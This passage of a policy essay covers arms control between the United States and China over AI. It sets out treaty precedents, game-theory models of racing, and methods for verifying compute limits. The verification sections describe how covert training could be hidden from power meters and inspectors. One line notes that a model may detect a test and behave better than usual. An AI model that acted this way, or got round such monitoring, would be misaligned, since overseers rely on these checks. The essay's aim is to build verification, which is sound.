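| Civilian use | Power, medicine | None | Very wide | Wide | Very wide |
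| Private developers | Some | Contractors | Mostly | Many | Nearly all |
| Speed of change | Slow | Slow | Slow | Moderate | Very fast |
| Visible from outside | Tests, large plants | Flight tests | Rarely | Rarely | Large data centers, public releases |

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, point out that chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, but are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Nobody knows how many China has. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s, if they ran at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. The difference between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is alone enough for about 45 such training runs at once. Many smuggled chips are probably scattered among small owners who could not combine them,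 but a treaty would still have to begin with a declaration of chip holdings that the other side had little means of checking.

The amount of plutonium in a bomb also changes little from year to year, while the compute needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling, as the comparison of Kimi K2 Thinking with Grok 4 suggests. A compute cap would therefore need regular revision, and each revision would reopen the argument over who must give up more.

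The nuclear comparison fails most clearly because AI models are much easier to copy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases their weights. A thief who steals a model's weights can also make thousands of copies, which is impossible with a stolen bomb. Germs are a better comparison, since anyone with the right skills can grow more from a small sample, but the biological weapons treaty failed worst of the earlier treaties.

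Civilian use and private ownership make AI most like chemicals. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas companies lead in AI. But the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to thousands of commercial plants, so private ownership does not rule out inspection. Chemicals are easier to inspect than AI chips, because inspectors can test a sample to find out whether it is a nerve agent, while the same chips can train a dangerous model one day and answer customers' questions the next.

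AI also changes much faster than countries negotiate treaties. The INF Treaty took six years from the first talks to signature. The chemical convention took more than a decade of serious negotiation and another four years to enter into force. A treaty that named particular models or test scores would be out of date before anyone ratified it. The chemical convention partly avoids this problem by banning any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including those invented after 1993. An AI treaty could similarly ban a use, such as helping someone make a pathogen, regardless of the model.

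Finally, a nuclear test shakes the ground and a missile test shows up on radar, but an AI training run gives no such signal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms-control checks rest on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, and that AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful behavior before it occurs. This is a strong objection to rules about what a model might do, but a weaker one to rules about how many chips a building holds, because inspectors could count the chips.

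One difference between nuclear weapons and AI is the motive to keep building. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, but they see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. This makes it harder to find a point at which both rivals have enough.

### Which treaty fits which commitment

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for common testing standards. It covers a huge private industry, protects trade secrets, applies the same rules to every member and already includes both the United States and China. The comparison is limited because inspectors can recognize a banned chemical far more reliably than anyone can yet recognize a dangerous AI model.

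A limit on large chip clusters would look more like the INF Treaty, with declared sites, a yearly quota of inspections and on-site counts. But that treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and neither the United States nor China will give up its large data centers. An AI treaty would have to set a ceiling above zero, which is harder to verify than a ban. China's nuclear record also suggests it would reject a ceiling that preserved the American lead.

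The NPT fits a different goal, which is to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists and from governments that don't yet have them. Washington and Beijing could agree on that while continuing to compete. Other countries would want something in return, such as access to safe models, and the arrangement would work only for models whose weights stayed secret.

A promise never to build a certain kind of AI, such as a system for designing biological weapons, would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention if it did not provide for inspections. Officials could cite the promise, but each government would suspect the other of cheating, and a government that complied could not prove it. The Baruch Plan is the precedent for a jointly owned AI laboratory, but nothing in current relations between the United States and China suggests that either would hand its best models to one.

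The Partial Test Ban suggests that the earliest achievable AI agreement might be a rule about something each side can already see. The closest AI equivalent to an atmospheric nuclear test is the release of an open-weight model, which the other government can test for itself. The two governments could agree to bar developers from publishing the weights of models above some level of danger, and each could check the other's compliance without sending inspectors. Closed models would continue to improve out of sight, as nuclear weapons did through underground tests. Because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, the rule would mainly restrict China, and Beijing has already refused one test ban that it thought was aimed at it. To make the rule acceptable, Washington would probably have to take on some obligation for closed models as well, and China could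 not check compliance with that from outside.

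## When rivals would rather agree than race

Two governments that distrust each other can still keep an agreement if each expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, addresses how patient they must be and how quickly each must notice the other's cheating.

### A game with two states

Suppose two states have agreed to hold back one kind of AI development, and each decides every month whether to comply. If both comply, each gets a payoff R. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets T, for temptation. If both race, each gets P. Assume T is larger than R, R is larger than P, and complying alone is worst of all. In this game, called the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better in any single month by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint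 to a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this picture of AI to people who favor racing and disputes it, partly because one state's racing makes its opponents more likely to race too.

Cheating looks less attractive when the agreement can continue for many months. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on next month's payoff compared with this month's. A state that always complies can expect a total of

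R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

Now suppose the other side discovers cheating after k months and responds by racing from then on. The cheater gets T for k months and P in every later month, which adds up to

T(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) + dᵏP/(1 − d).

Complying is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − dᵏ(T − P), and therefore

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

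With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. The month in which the punishment begins must therefore count at least half as much to the cheater as the present month. This means d must be at least 0.5 if discovery takes one month, 0.84 if it takes four months, and about 0.94 if it takes a year. Slow detection makes an agreement harder to keep because the cheater profits for longer and is punished later.

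A state may comply even when detection is uncertain. If the chance of detecting cheating is the same every month, similar algebra shows that a state with a d of 0.9 will comply as long as that chance is at least 11%. But a leader who expects to leave office soon, or who thinks the contest will end within a year, may have a much lower d.

The calculation also assumes that neither side has a lead when the race begins after cheating is discovered. A cheater might instead keep the lead it gained in secret, which would raise its payoff from that race above P = 1. If the payoff rose to 2.5, the right side of the condition would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. If it rose to 3, the payoff from mutual restraint, no amount of patience would make the agreement hold.

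### How large a lead a cheater could gain

The evaluator METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time of this measure at about 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year. So if one state froze its models and the other secretly continued at that pace for a year, the cheater's models could handle tasks about ten times as long. The gap would be a factor of 1.2 after one month and 1.8 after three. China's average lag of seven months corresponds to a factor of nearly four.

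The doubling time seems fairly reliable. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the human completion times, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error of that size would put the one-year gap at a factor of between about eight and thirteen. The time horizons of individual models were much less certain, but the illustration does not depend on them.

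A tenfold gap is harder to interpret. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that models do worse on messier work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that one tenfold increase, from 3 minutes to 30, was much easier than the next, from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

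A tenfold time horizon therefore doesn't mean ten times the military power. A secret project might also progress more slowly than an open one, because it would have to hide its chips and staff. But it could speed up if its models helped build their successors. The illustration supports only the conclusion that a delay in detection could matter a great deal for AI, even if the same delay would hardly matter for missile factories.

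### When racing might destroy both sides

The payoffs change if leaders believe that racing could end in disaster for everyone. Suppose a state that cheats alone runs some risk of losing control of its AI, and that it values the resulting disaster at −20. With an 8% risk, the temptation payoff (T) falls from 5 to (0.92 × 5) − (0.08 × 20) = 3, which equals the payoff for mutual restraint (R). At any higher risk, R exceeds T, so a state that trusts the other to comply has no reason to cheat, even if nobody would ever find out.

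The remaining problem is assurance. Suppose each state values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a mutual race at 1 and complying alone at 0. If a state thinks the other will comply with probability p, it expects 3p from complying and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should comply only if p is at least one half. Two states that both want restraint can therefore still race because each doubts the other. Monitoring has to meet different demands here, since each state needs evidence that the other has stopped more than it needs a threat to punish it.

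Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that rivals may race however large the catastrophe is. This can happen when a state expects its rival to go ahead regardless. The state then faces the threat of disaster whether or not it races, so only the fear of coming second influences its choice. Fear of catastrophe discourages a state from racing only to the extent that holding back would make the catastrophe less likely.

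*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how monitoring and trust affect such a race. The model has two firms, but the paper notes that it may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm advances its technology at a steady pace until it stops for good. The chance of disaster depends on how advanced the leading technology is, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Early on, each firm wants to continue regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high enough compared with the extra profit from continuing, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops.

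If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race never goes beyond the point where the risk of continuing outweighs the profit a firm would make by advancing while its rival stayed at its present level. Continuing is actually less profitable than that, so a firm at this point wants to stop. It also knows that its rival will see it stop and do the same.

This reasoning is weaker when each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is too long, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to follow in time. With a shorter delay, they always stop eventually, but each would rather confirm that the other has stopped first. The average overshoot beyond the safe stopping point then shrinks roughly in line with the delay.

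Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm suspect that its rival would never stop under any circumstances. For simplicity, they assume that the risk justifies stopping from the start. Both firms race to disaster when trust is low, and two rational firms very probably stop when it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome can be stable, and better monitoring can make matters worse. A firm loses less by waiting for proof when monitoring is better, so one that would have stopped unconditionally now waits for its rival to stop first. If detection becomes faster still, stopping early becomes stable again.

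Somewhat better intelligence about each other's AI projects would therefore not always help Washington and Beijing. Agreeing to stop on the same date would help, since neither would have to go first. But the model assumes that a firm that stops can never start again, whereas a government can restart a training run the next day. The model therefore leaves out the secret cheating that makes the prisoner's dilemma difficult.

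### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

In another group of models, competitors cannot agree to stop, but they can choose how careful to be. The best-known version is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the rules, a team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing to that rival.

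Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount L. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by cutting its safety to just below s − L. Winning this way is worth about s − L to the runner-up and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so it will overtake whenever e × s is greater than L. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety level to at most L/e, or can choose full safety if L is at least as large as e.

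When enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, that chance falls to 60%. Extra teams usually increase the danger because they narrow the gap between the top two teams.

Information can also increase the risk of disaster. Take two teams with e = 1, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67%. When capabilities range from 0 to 2, the chance is zero if neither team knows any capabilities and about 42% if both are public. Teams that know they are nearly level have more reason to cut safety than teams that cannot tell how close the race is.

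These results depend on the rule that the slightest lead wins everything. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed that rule in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), where a lead raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They compared races in which capabilities are unknown, known only to their owners, or public. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead matters more. Revealing capabilities can reduce or increase the danger, because rivals can be more careful if they learn that they are far apart but take more risks if they learn that they are close.

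*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a competitor far behind in a race becomes careful. Falling behind made players in the experiment more likely to choose unsafe options. People who think they are losing may gamble instead of giving up. If so, trying to calm a race by showing one side how far behind it is would be less likely to work.

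All of this concerns information about a rival's strength, which works differently from information about whether the rival is keeping a promise. As Fudenberg and Koh note, teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once and can't respond to what others do, so monitoring compliance doesn't arise. In practice, however, an inspector who checks whether a rival is keeping a promise is likely to learn something about its strength too.

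### The price of being inspected

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states run expensive arms races when they could agree on the same balance of power at a lower cost. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but a state can remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's central argument is that states often refuse inspections because they also show a rival where the state is weak.

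In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and the other decides whether to offer a deal or fight, where "fighting" includes war, sanctions and building more weapons. Monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. If satellites and spies already reveal enough, a deal is possible without inspectors. Otherwise the two states need a level of inspection that meets both conditions, and none exists if any inspection that reveals enough also reveals too much. The results are similar when both states can arm.

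Under these assumptions, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, however strong the temptation to cheat. If the other side saw any violation at once, the agreement would leave neither state worse off militarily than having no agreement, and both would save money. The monitoring wouldn't have to be perfect, because each state is better off inside the deal. But false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, since a state might be punished even when it complied.

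Iraq is their most striking case. By 1996 it had suspended its work on forbidden weapons, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide a weapons program, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the programs was also responsible for his personal safety. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons. In the 1920s and 1930s, naval treaties limited battleships, which spies could watch under construction. Attempts to limit aircraft failed, partly because Britain feared inspectors would discover how few supplies it had.

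Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it doesn't show how much of the arming the trade-off caused. Governments that cited security when they refused inspectors may also have had other reasons. Still, the theory explains why rivals limited some weapons and not others, which general mistrust does not.

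### What this means for data centers and models

Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Production is slow and happens at a few large plants, whereas the work on bombs can be quick and small and could take place at many military bases, so inspectors would have to see far more. AI has a similar division. Training a frontier model from scratch takes a large data center and months of work. Adapting a finished model for cyberattacks takes much less hardware and time, and could be done in an office building. A limit on very large training runs therefore has a much better chance than a ban on military adaptation.

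Inspections of data centers would still reveal a good deal, because customers' data, model weights and military work may sit on the same floors. China's government has more to lose from each visit because it publishes little about itself. The United States also has reason to be cautious, since its companies probably hold the more valuable technical secrets. Using separate buildings for frontier training and government work would ease the problem for both countries, though at some cost.

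For models, there is already an example within one country. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. A neutral inspector could ease the trade-off in roughly the same way, by seeing the secrets and reporting only the conclusions.

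The arrangement worked because Anthropic was willing to show METR its secrets and readers could decide to trust METR. For an inspector to work in American laboratories, Beijing would have to trust them not to cover up a violation, and Washington would have to trust them not to pass secrets to Beijing. Both concerns are reasonable given the history of weapons inspections in Iraq.

### Telling military uses from civilian ones

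Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have limited many of them. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that how hard a technology is to limit depends on how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian one, and on how deeply it is built into the civilian economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect a violation, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets if the technology is widespread. Technologies with both problems fall into what they call a dead zone for arms control.

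Most AI seems hard for rivals to limit by agreement. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, and the records of its work would look much the same until someone exploited a flaw. Inspecting the chips wouldn't settle the question either, since the same chips can do both kinds of work. Banks, hospitals and armies all want such models, so a ban would give up a lot of civilian value, and inspections would have to cover much of the economy.

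This is a good reason not to attempt an agreement on "military AI" in general, but narrower rules can avoid some of the problem. A limit on the size of training runs would apply to civilian and military projects alike, so inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles. That would have made tanks much easier to detect, but it would have done too much harm to civilian life. A training limit has the same drawback on a smaller scale, because it would also stop models that might have cured diseases or helped defend computer networks.

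Governments could also agree to limit physical equipment rather than software. An armed drone, for example, is easier to recognize than the software that steers it. Such limits would do nothing about cyberattacks, where the only equipment is an ordinary computer.

### States are not single players

The games above treat each country as one person with settled preferences, but a government's position often reflects the interests of particular organizations. During the negotiations on the INF missile treaty, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This conclusion changed the Soviet payoffs in the game, even though Soviet missiles had not changed. Coe and Vaynman write that the leaders then considered the risk of inspections mild and agreed to them.

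With AI the problem is greater, because private companies build the models. A president who promised restraint would have to make several competing companies keep the promise, each tempted to cheat. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a government that could not stop its companies would look like a rival that never stops, even if it sincerely wanted to stop. Beijing could therefore reasonably ask what legal power Washington had over American developers before discussing what Washington intended. Washington could ask the same about developers in China, though it would probably assume that Beijing could control them and blame Beijing for any violation.

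Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opposition mostly results from the trade-off, since hawks object when monitoring is too weak to rule out cheating. This is only partly convincing, because a company that sells chips, or an agency whose budget depends on the race, would have reason to oppose even a perfectly verifiable agreement.

Governments whose officials want different things from an agreement can sometimes reach one more easily than united governments. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and military advantage. Supporters of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defenses, pursued all three. An AI agreement could likewise win support from officials who fear losing control of the technology and from others who only want to slow the rival down.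 They would not have to agree on the value of R, but they might disagree over the first ambiguous inspection report. Some would treat it as a technical problem, and others as the excuse they wanted to leave the agreement.

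## How compliance could be checked

Verification means checking whether a party is keeping its promises. It has to be quick as well as accurate, because parties gain more from cheating when detection is slow. The difficulty of verification depends mainly on what the agreement forbids.

A limit on the size of training runs would be the simplest rule to check, since inspectors would only have to count operations. If the agreement required developers to test every new model in certain ways, inspectors would also have to confirm that the results were honest and that the developer was using the same model it had tested. A ban on a particular use, such as planning cyberattacks, would be the hardest to check, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one and can cause damage within hours.

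*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, set out a detailed scheme for verifying limits on AI training through the chips used for it. Much of the later work builds on this scheme. It doesn't cover how models are used, because anyone with a finished model can copy it undetectably and run it on the chips in gaming computers. Enforcing rules on use would therefore mean watching what people do on their own machines. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI in weapons and mobile devices among the hardest things to verify.

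*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two jobs in verifying even a simple limit on training. Inspectors must confirm that a country has described its declared computing accurately, and that it has no undeclared computing, either inside known data centers or in hidden ones. Checking only declared sites would miss the hidden ones, just as inspections of Iraq's declared nuclear sites missed its secret plants.

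### A training run seen from outside

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and a developer wants to reach it with H100s. In practice, each chip delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, roughly 40% of its peak. The run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so finishing in that time would take about 29,000 chips.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that an H100 in use draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server, and adds 60% for cooling. At that rate, the run would draw about 46 megawatts, as much as 39,000 average American homes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a lower figure of about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, which would reduce the run's draw to 38 megawatts. A developer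 willing to train for longer could use fewer chips and draw less power.

| Length of run | H100s needed | Power, with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 29,000 | 46 megawatts |
| 1 year | 7,900 | 13 megawatts |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 6 megawatts |

A training run that takes too long will be overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods. Parshall estimates that the longest run worth starting is about four and a half months at recent rates of progress. Under an agreement that slowed progress sharply, it would be about two years. A strict agreement would therefore make slow, inconspicuous runs more attractive.

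Who could detect the run's 46-megawatt load depends on where the run takes place. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much help they need from the suspected country. Satellites, customs records and informants need no help from that country, visits need its permission, and features inside chips need the chipmakers' help. The local power company would certainly know about the load. China's grid companies belong to the state, so Beijing could find out about such a site in China by asking them, while Washington would have to rely on satellites and spies.

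But a data center of this size is no longer unusual. The Horinger site in Inner Mongolia could do the whole run on little more than a third of its chips while the rest served customers, and a satellite image would look the same whether or not the run was taking place.

### Finding the chips

A chip registry would record the serial number and owner of every advanced AI chip, starting at the factory. Owners would report each sale or move, and inspectors would visit a sample of chips to confirm that nobody had resold them without reporting it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to work well for new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China's own chipmakers would also have to let foreigners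 count their output, which Beijing has given no sign of accepting.

Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. Those chips would still be enough for more than 30 simultaneous runs like the one above, if their owners could combine them.

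Satellites can find large data centers mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs rows of tall cooling towers, which look odd next to a building of only 2,000 square meters. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. In the one open test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but nobody had tried to hide the sites in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the 29,000-chip run.

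Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 homes use. They draw it day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing. Utilities have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of the network with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

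This also bears on the objection that a cheater could scatter a training run. Newer methods let separate groups of chips each train their own copy of a model and exchange updates only occasionally, so the chips no longer have to share a building. Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations over two years would need about 131 groups of 16 H100s. (The estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the number of chips in the table.) About 235,000 American businesses and factories use enough power to mask one such group. A random visit would have a 131 in 235,000 chance of finding one, so the number of visits n needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one satisfies

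1 − (1 − 131/235,000)ⁿ = 0.95,

which gives about 5,300 visits over the two years. The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections every year. A run ten times as large would need ten times as many hiding places, so about 270 visits a year would be enough. A run ten times smaller would take 24,000 a year. Scattering is thus a much better way to hide small runs than large ones.

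All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the meters, as Parshall acknowledges. The method would help a government catch a company that was hiding chips, but a government that was itself cheating would control the meters and could build its own power plant off the grid. Beijing and Washington would each have to let the other check its raw electricity data, and neither has an obvious reason to trust the result. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

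### Checking what declared chips have done

Inspectors at a declared data center could compare serial numbers with the registry, add up the site's capacity, read activity logs and look for signs of tampering. They can't tell what a rack of chips was computing last month just by looking at it. Wasil and colleagues consider occasional visits, a permanent presence and short-notice visits in response to suspicions, all of which have precedents in arms control.

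Shavit's scheme addresses this by having the chips keep records. At random moments, a chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and computes a hash, a short code that would change if any of the copied data changed. It stores the hash where the owner can't alter it. The developer keeps a full record of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later choose chips at random, read their hashes and ask the developer for the training record that explains each one. They then re-run parts of that training to check that the results match. A developer who lied would have to invent a different training history that produced the same hashes, which Shavit thinks would be very difficult.

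Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a forbidden run used 29,000 of 20 million chips, or about 0.14%, checking 1,600 chips at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one that had taken part. Shavit also considered a harder case, a run of 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching such a run within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 or so inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

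These numbers are encouraging, but they depend on every chip being registered and keeping accurate logs. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Shavit also found no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt at first.

Re-running the training is awkward too, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different chips. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a language model whose training anyone can repeat, step by step, with exactly the same result on different types of hardware. However, its main calculations ran several times slower than usual, which no frontier developer would accept willingly. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) avoid most of that slowdown by taking quick fingerprints of the model's behavior during training and replaying only occasional sections.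 They tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, far smaller than Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has about a trillion.

Finished models pose a similar problem, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. *DiFR* (2025) compares each token (piece of text) in an answer with what a trusted copy of the model would produce from the same random starting number. With no more than 300 tokens, the method could reliably detect that an operator had secretly compressed a model. Inspectors could use it to check that a data center was running the model that passed the agreed tests.

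Re-running work can show that a declared job took place, but not that the chips did no other work. To check for hidden work, inspectors could measure the chips' electricity use. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a power reading could fail to rule out, as a share of what the chips could do at full speed. The worst-case figure was 116%, which is above 100% because the hidden work might use a number format that runs faster than the declared one. A schedule designed to hide work from the meter concealed at least 41%. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions and imposed the strictest limits considered in the paper, the figure fell to 5.9%.

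Even 5.9% is a lot of computation at a large site. The figure comes from older A100 chips, but if it also held for H100s, an operator with 29,000 of them could hide about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate for training Kimi K2 Thinking. Power readings would therefore be useful for enforcing a high limit, but much less useful for a low one.

Other researchers have tried to identify the type of work from a chip's electrical pattern. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97% accuracy in distinguishing training from running a finished model and from non-AI work on a single H200 chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the electrical pattern of permitted work and flagged anything different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden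 among ordinary use, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This test also used a single chip, and the model had only 168 million parameters. The monitor failed badly when the original recording of permitted work was contaminated with training, because it could then miss hidden training without raising an alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to control that recording very carefully.

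One power meter for a whole data center would be cheaper than a sensor on every chip. Training often draws power in a regular rhythm that a meter can detect, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that equipment between the chips and the meter can filter that rhythm out.

Network monitoring provides a separate check. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, which a device on the cable called a network tap can copy. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine the devices before installation, and some versions would work with existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to record fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a cluster, for comparison with the operator's declaration. The design does not determine which work is allowed, and it can't detect undeclared clusters.

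The most precise checks would come from features inside the chips that could report what work they do or block work that the agreement forbids. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it sold graphics chips designed to slow down if they detected cryptocurrency mining. By May 2022, a mining company had announced software that removed the limit completely, and its customers had far fewer resources than a government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that international proposals depend on chip features that do not yet exist in a reliable enough form.

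China and the United States would also have trouble trusting each other's chip suppliers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building any backdoors. Beijing would be very unlikely to let American chips report on Chinese laboratories, and Washington would trust Huawei's chips even less. A separate device that both sides had taken apart and approved seems much more plausible.

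### Testing a model without handing it over

The main difficulty in checking an agreement on testing is letting a rival examine a model without giving it away. Harack and colleagues propose running the tests in a data center that both countries have verified, while Baker and colleagues propose using a small cluster that both can physically guard. The developer would bring an encrypted copy of its model, and inspectors would compare the copy's hash with that of the model in the developer's own data center. Each side would load its tests, and the computer would report only the agreed results. Both sides would then confirm that the computer's memory was empty.

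The cluster used for testing could be small, since testing needs much less compute than training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that even prototype quantities of hardware trusted by several countries could make such tests possible, long before anyone could install it in every data center.

The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026), a Washington think tank, describes a more ambitious version in which a trusted AI system reads the secret material, gives a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then has its memory wiped. The system could examine far more than a single test score. But both governments would have to trust it, and neither would accept the other's best model. They might settle on an open-weight model that each could study, though nobody can yet prove that a model has no hidden behavior.

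A protected room also doesn't make the tests any better. If a model detects a test and behaves better than usual, the inspectors will get an authentic but misleading result.

### People who know

Large projects need many people, any of whom might report a violation. Parshall estimates that even the scattered run above would need one or two technicians working full time on repairs, besides the electricians and building staff who might wonder about the equipment. If 100 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

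Governments could raise those odds by offering rewards and a safe way to report. Wasil and colleagues point to the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Its program paid $83 million to three people in one case against Merrill Lynch. Inspectors could also interview staff regularly, so employees could speak without having to seek out a foreigner. Baker and colleagues regard these methods as the closest to ready because they need no new technology.

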